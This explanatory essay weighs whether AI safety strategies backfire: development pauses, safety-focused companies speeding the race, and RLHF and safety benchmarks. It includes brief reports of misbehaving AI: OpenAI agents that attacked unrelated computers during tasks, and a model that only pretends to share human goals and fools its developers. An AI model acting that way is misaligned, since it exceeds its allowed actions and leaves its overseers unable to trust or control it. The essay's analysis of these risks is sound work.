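# When AI safety strategies backfire: how strong is the case against each?

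## What is a backfire claim, and what makes one strong?

A backfire claim is the claim that a strategy leaves the world worse off than not using it if the future its supporters planned for does not arrive. People who worry about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed many strategies for reducing them, including pausing development, founding companies that put safety first, regulating the industry and warning the public. Nearly all of these strategies have critics who share the worry but expect the strategy to make matters worse, usually because they think it suits one future and would do damage in another.

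A pause in development is the plainest example, and a small one was under way at the end of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model) and to improve its alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

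The frontier means the most capable AI systems at a given time and the companies that build them. If the rest of the frontier holds back too, everyone gains time to study the systems they have, and nobody loses ground. If the others carry on, those who pause may fall behind. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* argues that if America pauses and China does not, America will be where it was before the pause, except that China will have caught up. Weak enforcement also mostly holds back the careful companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

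A strategy's favoured scenario is the future in which it works as its supporters intend. For the pause, that means rivals match it. There are reasons to doubt that they will. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national strategic advisory committee on AI, answered the American appeals to slow down by saying "Development is paramount" at a forum in Hong Kong, though speakers there did see room for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

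Even so, a pause is not necessarily a mistake just because a rival carries on. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the pause. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted Amodei's announcement to the forum LessWrong, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay changed little. A pause may also affect how fast rivals progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers trail the American frontier by six or seven months and would trail by 13 or 14 if they could not learn from American models and methods. On that estimate, an American slowdown would slow China too, so it is wrong to assume that China would continue at full speed.

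### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who warns that a pause "would backfire" may mean only that it would help less than its supporters hope. Energy economists call this a rebound effect. A driver who buys an efficient car and then drives further loses part of the fuel saving, but still burns less fuel than before if the extra driving is modest. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, an August 2023 essay, complains that critics of a pause rarely say whether they think it "net-harmful in expectation" or merely less helpful than a naive estimate suggests. The dispute was over compute overhang. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI models, and an overhang is compute that accumulates while development is paused and could allow a sudden jump when it resumes. If such a jump cancelled half the time gained by a pause, the pause would still have gained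 the other half.

A more serious claim, and the backfire claim proper, is that the strategy does net harm in some futures. Nora Belrose raised it in the discussion of her essay *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), after a defender of pausing described a limited pause as a stop-gap on the way to international regulation. She asked whether the stop-gap would be worse than no pause at all if the regulation never came. The question is fair, but someone can answer yes and still support the pause, just as people wear seat belts knowing that a belt will occasionally trap a passenger in a burning car.

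The strongest claim is that the strategy does net harm on average, when each possible future is weighted by its probability. Belrose makes this claim too: she wrote that even if a pause turned out well for alignment research, it would probably be bad for humanity's future overall. Only this claim implies that doing nothing would be better than using the strategy. (A strategy that achieves less than hoped may still deserve rejection because the same effort would achieve more elsewhere, but that argument is about priorities and doesn't require showing harm.) In much of the public argument, people go from claiming harm in some possible future to claiming harm on average without saying how likely that future is.

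A safety strategy can also fail without backfiring. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists conditions under which techniques for making AI safe stop providing safety. One of its examples is the proposal to build only 2010-level AI. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but the benefits of going further are so large that many developers would ignore the proposal. If everyone ignored it, it would fail without hurting anyone. A technique that does not work causes harm when people rely on it. If an AI system only pretends to share human goals and its developers think their technique has worked, they may deploy the system or make it more powerful when they would otherwise have held back.

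### The break-even rule

The step from harm in some futures to harm on average takes a little arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability of the favoured scenario. Let *G* be the gain from the strategy if that scenario arrives and *L* the loss if it does not, with both measured against the counterfactual and in the same unit. The average effect of the strategy is

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This equals zero when *p* = *L*/(*G* + *L*), the break-even probability. On average, the strategy does net harm if *p* is below that value and net good if *p* is above it.

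Suppose a pause would cut the chance of catastrophe by 6 percentage points if rivals joined in and raise it by 2 points if they did not. With *G* = 6 and *L* = 2, the break-even probability is 2/8, or 25 per cent. If rivals have a 40 per cent chance of joining, the pause lowers the expected risk by 1.2 points, and if they have a 10 per cent chance, it raises the risk by the same amount. The break-even probability depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so a critic and a supporter who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is may still agree on it.

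Theorists of medical decision-making use the same rule, although it has not caught on widely among practising doctors. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) sets out Pauker and Kassirer's classic version, in which a doctor with no further tests to order should treat a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + *B*/*H*). Here *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. This threshold equals *H*/(*B* + *H*), the same formula, and it can be almost any probability. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

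The classic medical formula also requires the probability of the disease to be independent of the value of the outcomes. Djulbegovic and his co-authors show that this breaks down when doctors define a disease by the very event the treatment should prevent, such as a recurring blood clot, because the event then counts twice. A similar problem can arise when someone defines the scenario that favours a pause as "the pause succeeds". It is safer to define the scenario by facts an observer could check without knowing the eventual outcome, such as whether the leading Chinese developers stopped training larger models.

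One company's pause may change what its rivals do, whereas giving a patient a pill does not change whether she was ill to begin with. So *p* should be the probability that rivals stop *given that this company has paused*. That may be higher than the probability that they would have stopped anyway, or lower if they see a chance to get ahead.

The main difficulty is that *G* and *L* are usually guesses. Doctors can estimate theirs from trials on thousands of patients, but nobody has run a trial of what happens when one country stops building frontier AI. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's delay, Roger Dearnaley gave some numbers to explain why the company would not stop alone: perhaps an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, and 60 per cent if somebody else does. That makes *L* 20 points, provided Anthropic would otherwise have got there first.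 He gave no figure for a world in which everyone slows down, and the break-even probability depends on it. If the chance of a good outcome in that world is 90 per cent, *G* is 10 points, and stopping improves the odds only if rivals are more than 67 per cent likely to follow. If it is 95 per cent, *G* is 15 points and the break-even probability drops to 57 per cent.

If the guesses in the earlier example, 6 and 2, could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the break-even probability lies anywhere between 8 and 57 per cent. *Support of personalized medicine through risk-stratified treatment recommendations* describes a proposal by Quanstrum and Hayward to replace the single treatment threshold with two. Doctors should recommend the treatment above the upper threshold and advise against it below the lower one. Between the two, the evidence does not settle the matter. In the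 example, a critic of the pause would have a firm case if rivals had a 5 per cent chance of joining, but not if they had a 30 per cent chance, which falls between the thresholds. The break-even rule also uses one *L* for every disappointing future, which is acceptable for judging a single claim but too crude for choosing among strategies across several futures.

### Four tests

The strength of a backfire claim depends on whether its mechanism is real, how large the effect is compared with what would have happened otherwise, how likely the futures are in which the mechanism operates, and whether redesigning the strategy could remove it.

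Asking about the mechanism often shows that one slogan covers several different claims. Belrose expects alignment research to stagnate during a pause because researchers would have no new systems to test their speculations on. The argument in Astral Codex Ten is about losing a lead. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht thinks advocates of moratoria are mistaken about the politics, even if they are right about the risks. Evidence for one of these mechanisms doesn't support the other two.

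The size of a backfire effect matters because most backfire mechanisms are side effects. A pause delays dangerous systems directly, while any lead it gives rivals depends on how they react. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that we should doubt that a second-order effect outweighs the first-order one until someone has examined the particulars. That seems right as a starting point, but side effects are sometimes larger. By Amodei's own figures, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese models. Anthropic could lose its place among American companies, but the delay could hardly put Chinese models ahead.

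Critics tend to be vaguest about how likely the bad futures are. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), did state a condition: if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects under the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. That claim can be checked in principle. But when Zilan Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, nobody had a clear answer. If the warning applies to a lead of any size, it can't be tested as a forecast.

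The question about design is the one most likely to defeat a claim altogether. A company can make its promise to pause conditional on its rivals pausing too, and outside inspectors can check that they have. In the worked example, a conditional promise might cut *L* from 2 to 0.5, which would lower the break-even probability from 25 per cent to about 8. Such changes have drawbacks. If every company makes its promise conditional on the others, none may ever pause, and the safer design then avoids harm only because it has no effect. A backfire claim is an objection to the strategy itself only if it holds under every practical redesign; otherwise it is advice on how to carry the strategy out.

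### What the evidence can show

Formal models show what follows from a set of assumptions, and they are most useful for exposing which assumption the conclusion depends on most. The break-even rule is a very simple model. ChinaTalk's figure of 13 or 14 months comes largely from another, in which the think tank IFP starts from an American advantage of roughly 16 to 1 in compute and converts it into months using the past relation between compute and capability. If that relation changes, the number of months changes too, and checking the algebra won't reveal this.

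Historical examples can show that a mechanism has operated somewhere. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that England burned far more coal after James Watt made the steam engine more efficient, so a rebound in use can more than cancel the saving. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of safety measures in groups of AI agents, draws on research into risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks once they feel protected. It cites a finding by Hagel and Meeuwisse that compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey were associated with more aggressive play. This is evidence of a change in behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether the helmets caused the change or, more importantly, whether injuries rose or fell overall. Any inference from hockey players to AI companies is even less certain.

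Experiments can settle cause and effect, but only for narrow questions. *Cognitive Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a test of protective instructions added to the prompts of language models. In a model from the French company Mistral, the instructions raised the rate of fabricated answers on one type of weakness from 0.40 to 0.88. A three-minute lesson on the same method improved the performance of human volunteers by 7.9 per cent. A safety measure can therefore backfire badly in one system and help elsewhere, and developers would do well to test each measure in each system before relying on it. These results have no bearing on whether a pause would help China, which a laboratory experiment cannot test.

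Observed events bear most directly on the real question, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Anthropic's delay shows that a leading company can hold back a model without a matching commitment from its rivals, which some people had doubted. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that his company had also slowed down and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal. But each event happens only once, so we can't see what would have happened if the company had pressed on. OpenAI also had its own safety troubles that autumn. For both reasons, its slowdown is poor evidence that one company's restraint leads another to hold back.

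## Do safety-focused companies speed up the race?

In September 2026, the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier of AI. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expected others would find it hard to catch up. People who feared that someone else would develop AI carelessly founded both companies. Their critics see this as an obvious backfire, because the people most worried about a race are now leading it.

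The founders reasoned that powerful AI was coming whether they built it or not. OpenAI's 2018 charter says that policy work and safety advocacy would not be enough, so OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also promises that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping.

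Amodei gives Anthropic's version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way was to show that a company could build carefully and still succeed commercially, and so to make safety something that companies compete on. He calls this a race to the top. As thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, this means setting an example and relying on something like market forces to make rivals follow, not building safe AI before others can build the unsafe kind.

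The strategy therefore works only if other companies would have built powerful AI about as fast without the careful company, and if they pick up better habits from it.

Critics argue that a new competitor makes everyone faster. It gives rivals a reason to hurry, and it attracts investors who might not otherwise have put money into AI and talented people who would rather work for an ethical company. Its successes also show everyone else which methods work, which may be the most valuable thing it gives them. (Safety techniques can have the same effect, but that is a separate dispute about research.) thezvi accepts that rivals copy Anthropic but sees this as the problem, because they copy its race towards superintelligence as well as its good practices. He argues that this is a bad trade-off if the "top" is still far from safe enough.

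### From OpenAI to Claude

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, in large part because they did not trust Google, which had bought the London laboratory DeepMind the year before, to develop AI on its own. OpenAI's effect on the race is hard to judge. Google had most of the leading researchers, and in 2017 its staff published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Without OpenAI, Google would probably have kept its lead for years. It would also have had less reason to hurry, because it already had a very profitable business and releasing a chatbot that made mistakes could have hurt its reputation.

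GPT-3 is better evidence for the critics. OpenAI's 2020 language model had 175 billion parameters, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind, and it showed that making such models bigger kept making them more useful. OpenAI published the method in a paper, and within two years Google, DeepMind, and Microsoft working with Nvidia had each trained a larger model. Models were already growing, and Microsoft had announced one with 17 billion parameters a few months before GPT-3, so somebody would have reached that size eventually. But few companies were then willing to spend millions of dollars to find out whether size alone would work. GPT-3 probably sped up the race by a year or more, although nobody can measure this.

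Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI at the time, and several of GPT-3's main authors left with him to found Anthropic in 2021. So the strongest evidence that safety-minded people sped up AI concerns work they did before Anthropic existed. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his colleagues left because OpenAI's leaders did not seem to take the risks seriously. He described the years since as "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of running such a company, and cited Anthropic's early investment in interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. But such an experiment works only if neither company influences the other, and critics argue that Anthropic changed how OpenAI behaved.

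One episode suggests that they have. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google responded with an internal "code red", according to The New York Times, and announced its own chatbot. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. It later said that it had not wanted to speed up AI progress, and that it released Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

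Anthropic deserves credit for holding back a product for most of a year and giving up the chance to be first. But The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders rushed ChatGPT out partly because they had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's existence added to the pressure even while the company was trying not to. The report relies on insiders' memories, and OpenAI had the technology and a commercial motive regardless. Without Anthropic, ChatGPT might have appeared in spring 2023 instead of autumn 2022. That delay would have been worthwhile, but it would hardly have changed the course of events.

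### Did rivals race to the top?

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models reached a level before the safeguards were ready. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, 16 companies promised governments meeting in Seoul that they would publish similar policies.

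This was probably in part the race to the top working as its inventors hoped, but others were also pressing companies to adopt such policies. The testing group now called METR had developed the idea and was urging it on several companies, and the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Without Anthropic, rivals would likely still have published something, perhaps later and with less in it.

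The best evidence for a mechanism by which rivals copy good practice is a story from Amodei's second essay, which thezvi quotes. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he says, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. thezvi likes the story but cautions that people who want a job at Anthropic know what it wants to hear, so rivals may overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. The story also comes from Amodei himself, whose strategy is in question.

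Rivals copied the levels and the tests more readily than the promise to stop. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic also loosened its policy in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That condition reflects a reasonable worry about pausing alone, but the worry applied just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The pledge suited a world in which rivals or governments would soon make it too, and Anthropic withdrew it when they did not.

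Seven months later Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, though earlier in 2026 he had called substantially slowing the technology untenable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his plan began with independent evaluators working inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would seek wider agreement abroad.

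The replies came quickly. Altman said that OpenAI agreed and would also accept the evaluators, and that he saw no need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed that development should slow. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but wanted to spread the benefits of AI faster. Musk wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the full plan.

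OpenAI's position had changed since early June, when it argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must set the rules. A day later Anthropic said the world should have the option of a pause, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. But OpenAI already had a reason to slow down before Amodei's essay appeared. Between June and September its own agents had attacked computers that had nothing to do with their task, and the company had paused training for more than two weeks before the essay appeared. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

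Only the inspection part of the plan spread. On 29 September six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and sets no limit on speed. Inspectors can check whether a company runs the tests it claims to run, but agreeing on how fast AI is improving itself is much harder. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that nobody watching a data centre from the street can tell whether it is training the next model or helping people cook.

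Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning that race and preparing to sell its shares to the public. Self-interest doesn't make the proposal for a common slowdown wrong. A slowdown would keep the leader in front, which gives rivals a reason to distrust the terms, but it would also cost the leader more revenue than anyone else. Still, between 2021 and 2026 Anthropic went from holding back a product to avoid speeding up progress to having more to lose from a slowdown than almost anyone, and its critics had predicted something like this.

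### Why an extra team can make everyone less careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model behind much of this debate. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

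Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, themselves included, and that all have settled on the same *s*. One of them considers cutting its safety by a small amount *ε*. The cut raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, so the extra chance brings in *εse*/*μ*. On the other side, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an added risk of *ε*, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

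*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

The number of teams affects only how often a team expects to suffer from its own recklessness, which happens when it wins. A team expects to win half the time with one rival but a fifth of the time with four, so more rivals give it less reason to be careful.

Knowledge also makes matters worse for another reason. If everyone can see everyone's capability, the strongest team wins, but it has to protect its lead, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. It would do so if the expected value were higher than (1 − *e*)*s*, the value of letting the leader win. The leader can prevent this by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ/*e*. When enmity (*e*) is 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader takes so few precautions that the probability of disaster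 is 80 per cent. Teams that can see they are almost level cut nearly all their precautions, whereas teams that know nothing about capability prepare for an average race.

With *μ* and *e* both set to 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
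| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

An extra team can reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams gamble, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. More knowledge may sometimes reduce the danger too. In a different model, by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies find it harder to keep to a slower pace when capabilities are hidden.

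The model describes the harm from an additional competitor well, but it leaves out the benefit that Anthropic claims. Its teams differ in ability but not in their concern for safety, so it can't represent a team that takes more care than its position in the race requires, or rivals that learn from that team. It also takes the number of teams as given. If someone else would have entered the race in the careful company's place, *n* is the same with or without that company, and the table is no argument against founding it.

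The formulas do suggest that a careful company could also help by reducing what its rivals lose if they come second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a pledge by every competitor to give away part of any enormous profit. If the winner gives up half, and the companies regard the donation as a fifth as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. For two teams that know each other's strength, the chance of disaster drops from 67 to 45 per cent. OpenAI's old promise to stop and assist a careful rival rested on the same idea, although it does little good unless the rival believes it.

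### How people behave in a race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game of this kind. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Each participant ran a company competing against one rival. In every round, both chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending. Whoever was ahead at the end won a large prize but could then lose everything. This risk rose with how often the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

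The two researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People facing a ceiling of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and a separate test of appetite for risk did not predict who would choose unsafe development. When the researchers then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that people copied their rivals. For someone who had just played safe, seeing the rival choose unsafe development raised the odds of switching to it by about 90 per cent.

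The evidence for the pattern in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, the odds of an unsafe choice were about a quarter lower for each step a player was ahead, so those who were behind took more risks (*p* = 0.048). Without an adjustment for first-round choices, the link was smaller and not statistically significant (*p* = 0.113). It disappeared among people who had just chosen unsafe development, and a simpler analysis that assumed the same effect for everyone showed a slight link in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these analyses as exploratory and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

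If the results hold up, they support both sides of the argument. People who copy recklessness may also copy restraint, and participants were more likely to switch to playing safe when their rival had just done so, as the race to the top requires. But a careful company that takes the lead puts its rivals behind, and people who are behind may take more risks. Every race had only two players, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a competitor. The players also risked only their own winnings. Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI models play the game in groups of three to five and found no single effect of group size. Some of the models could state the rules but lost track of the score, so that result is weak evidence about companies.

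### How large the effect could be

Gan (2026) quantifies the race in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. He assumes that companies divide their compute among serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable, and that they share the danger of a catastrophe. He splits the hazard (the monthly chance of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet) into two parts. State hazard comes from using a model at its present level of capability, and step hazard comes from moving to a stronger one. Going slower leaves more time to learn about safety before each step, but it also adds months of exposure to state hazard at each level.

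A company deciding whether to delay by a month weighs the hazard it would avoid against what it would give up. Companies that all obeyed a common rule would accept the delay if it cut the total hazard over the whole period by only 0.25 per cent, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. Three racing companies would each require a cut of 8.3 per cent. Each counts only a third of the hazard it creates, which adds 0.5 points to the cut it requires, and the fear of losing the commercial prize adds the other 7.5. In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Two companies take nearly 28 months, with a 53 per cent chance. Under a common rule, companies take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

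Gan took the 75 per cent risk at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at the assumed speed. The results are therefore not forecasts. If the full-speed risk is 25 per cent instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. The numbers are useful for comparing one effect with another and for roughly estimating how much good a careful third company must do to make up for joining the race, a question the two camps usually leave open.

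Suppose the careful company's example leads all three companies to raise the share of compute they spend on safety from 5 to 10 per cent. In Gan's model, the risk then falls from 75 to 67.5 per cent, less than one might expect, because safer companies race harder. If a careless company would otherwise have taken the third place, the careful one has lowered the risk by 7.5 points. If the place would have stayed empty, the risk would have been 53 per cent, so the careful company has raised it by 14.5 points. By the break-even rule, founding the company reduces risk on average only if the chance that someone else would have taken the place is above 66 per cent. If its example raised safety spending to 25 per cent at all three companies, the risk would be 53.6 per cent, about the same as with two companies, so founding it would be worthwhile even if a replacement was unlikely.

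### Would someone else have taken their place?

The defence of both companies depends heavily on that chance, which has changed over time. Amodei has argued that the recipe for powerful AI, mostly data and raw computation, is so simple that somebody was bound to follow it. By 2026 he was plainly right. Google, Meta, Musk's xAI and several Chinese companies were all training large models, and if Anthropic had closed, its staff and customers would have gone to competitors within weeks. His claim was much less obvious in 2015, or in 2019, when hardly anyone was investing heavily in larger models.

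Some of the replacements also exist because of the companies they would replace. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Musk founded xAI in 2023 after falling out with OpenAI, which he had helped to start as a counterweight to Google. Each founder thought the existing companies could not be trusted, and anyone who thinks so can make the same argument for starting one more careful competitor. A founder who justifies a new company by saying that others would take its place should also consider how many imitators it will create.

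The backfire claim is therefore fairly strong against OpenAI's work up to 2022, because OpenAI became a determined competitor and showed that the method worked while few others were trying it. The claim is weaker against the founding of Anthropic, because the founders already worked at the frontier and would have sped up OpenAI if they had stayed. It gives little reason for Anthropic to shut down now.

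The argument that safety-focused companies speed up the race is most useful for deciding how close to the lead such a company should be. Amodei argues that when many actors can build powerful AI, how they build it matters enormously. But a company can set an example without being first, and thezvi says Amodei admits this. In Gan's model, if one of three racing companies almost stops its capability research, the others slow down somewhat and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, close to the figure for two companies. A company that held back that far would struggle to pay for its computers, and Gan finds that if the commercial prize were smaller, rivals might respond to modest restraint by speeding up. A company that stayed a few months behind the leader, as Anthropic tried to do in 2022, would give up less revenue than one that almost stopped, and would give its rivals less reason to hurry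 than one that led.

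## Can safety research itself raise the danger?

One reason to start a careful AI company is that its staff can do safety research on the most capable models. But safety research has critics too, many of them in the field. Some think it makes AI more useful and so brings dangerous systems closer. Others worry that it fixes the problems executives can see, and that the executives then release models with problems they can't see. Safety techniques may also give developers too much confidence, or postpone a failure until AI is powerful enough to do far more damage.

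The case for safety research is strongest if developers would have built powerful AI about as fast without it, and if they use the results to make that AI safer.

### Did human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model that has only been pretrained is erratic and poor at following instructions. In RLHF, people rate its answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly. If the raters favour harmless answers, the model gives more of them. But raters also favour helpful answers, so the same training makes the model a better product.

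Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, which he saw as a step towards supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily judge. OpenAI later used the method in ChatGPT. Two months after the chatbot's release, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that RLHF had added little commercial value, because training a model to imitate good examples works nearly as well, and that other developers would have adopted it once it was profitable. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a per cent over those years and brought powerful AI "a few days" closer.

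Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, was baffled by this. He commented that RLHF was roughly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Nobody outside OpenAI and its offshoot Anthropic had built anything similar. Christiano replied that ChatGPT took off because anyone could talk to it and few people had noticed how good language models already were. He guessed that without its release, powerful AI would have come 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka guessed 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of that to RLHF, which comes to at least 4 to 8 weeks, perhaps ten times Christiano's figure.

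Most of the gap comes from a disagreement about how good a chatbot OpenAI could have built without RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons between an OpenAI model trained to imitate highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF, which suggested a real but modest improvement. Habryka pointed to Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and called it "economically unviable". But his belief rested on another commenter's guess, and others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. One participant suggested that RLHF matters less for producing good answers than for avoiding bad ones. If so, average test scores understate RLHF's commercial value, because a company deciding whether to release a chatbot worries most about its worst answers.

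RLHF therefore probably brought powerful AI closer by a few days to a couple of months. Whether that was worth it depends on what safety researchers gained. Christiano argued that they couldn't study how the simplest method fails until somebody had built it, and that more ambitious proposals use the same components. But he conceded that he had expected those proposals to start working on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and lost little, which weakens his case more than the dispute over how much RLHF sped up AI does.

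One commenter claimed that Christiano's work on RLHF made no difference if others would have developed it anyway. Christiano answered that doing things sooner matters, but that is true of the harm as well as the benefit. If others would have developed the same method a year later, both the commercial boost and the help to researchers came a year early. Knowing that others would have done the work doesn't settle which effect was larger.

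### Safety scores that measure ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked beyond RLHF to the tests the whole field uses to judge its progress. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and gave each model a capability score based on the single factor that explained about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then checked whether safety tests ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent means the same order, zero means no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

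| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike regardless of age, sex or race | 33.2% |
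| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the two main American college entrance tests have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. A test like TruthfulQA mostly measures general ability, so a company can train a larger model and present its higher score as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The study is weaker evidence that safety research speeds up AI. It shows that more capable models get better safety scores, which does not mean that work on safety makes models more capable. The Brier score, one of the study's own examples, measures how closely a model's stated confidence matches the outcome. Across language models, its correlation with accuracy is 95.5 per cent. But a researcher comparing several techniques on the same model can still use it to find which one makes the model's confidence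 more realistic, even if none makes the model more accurate.

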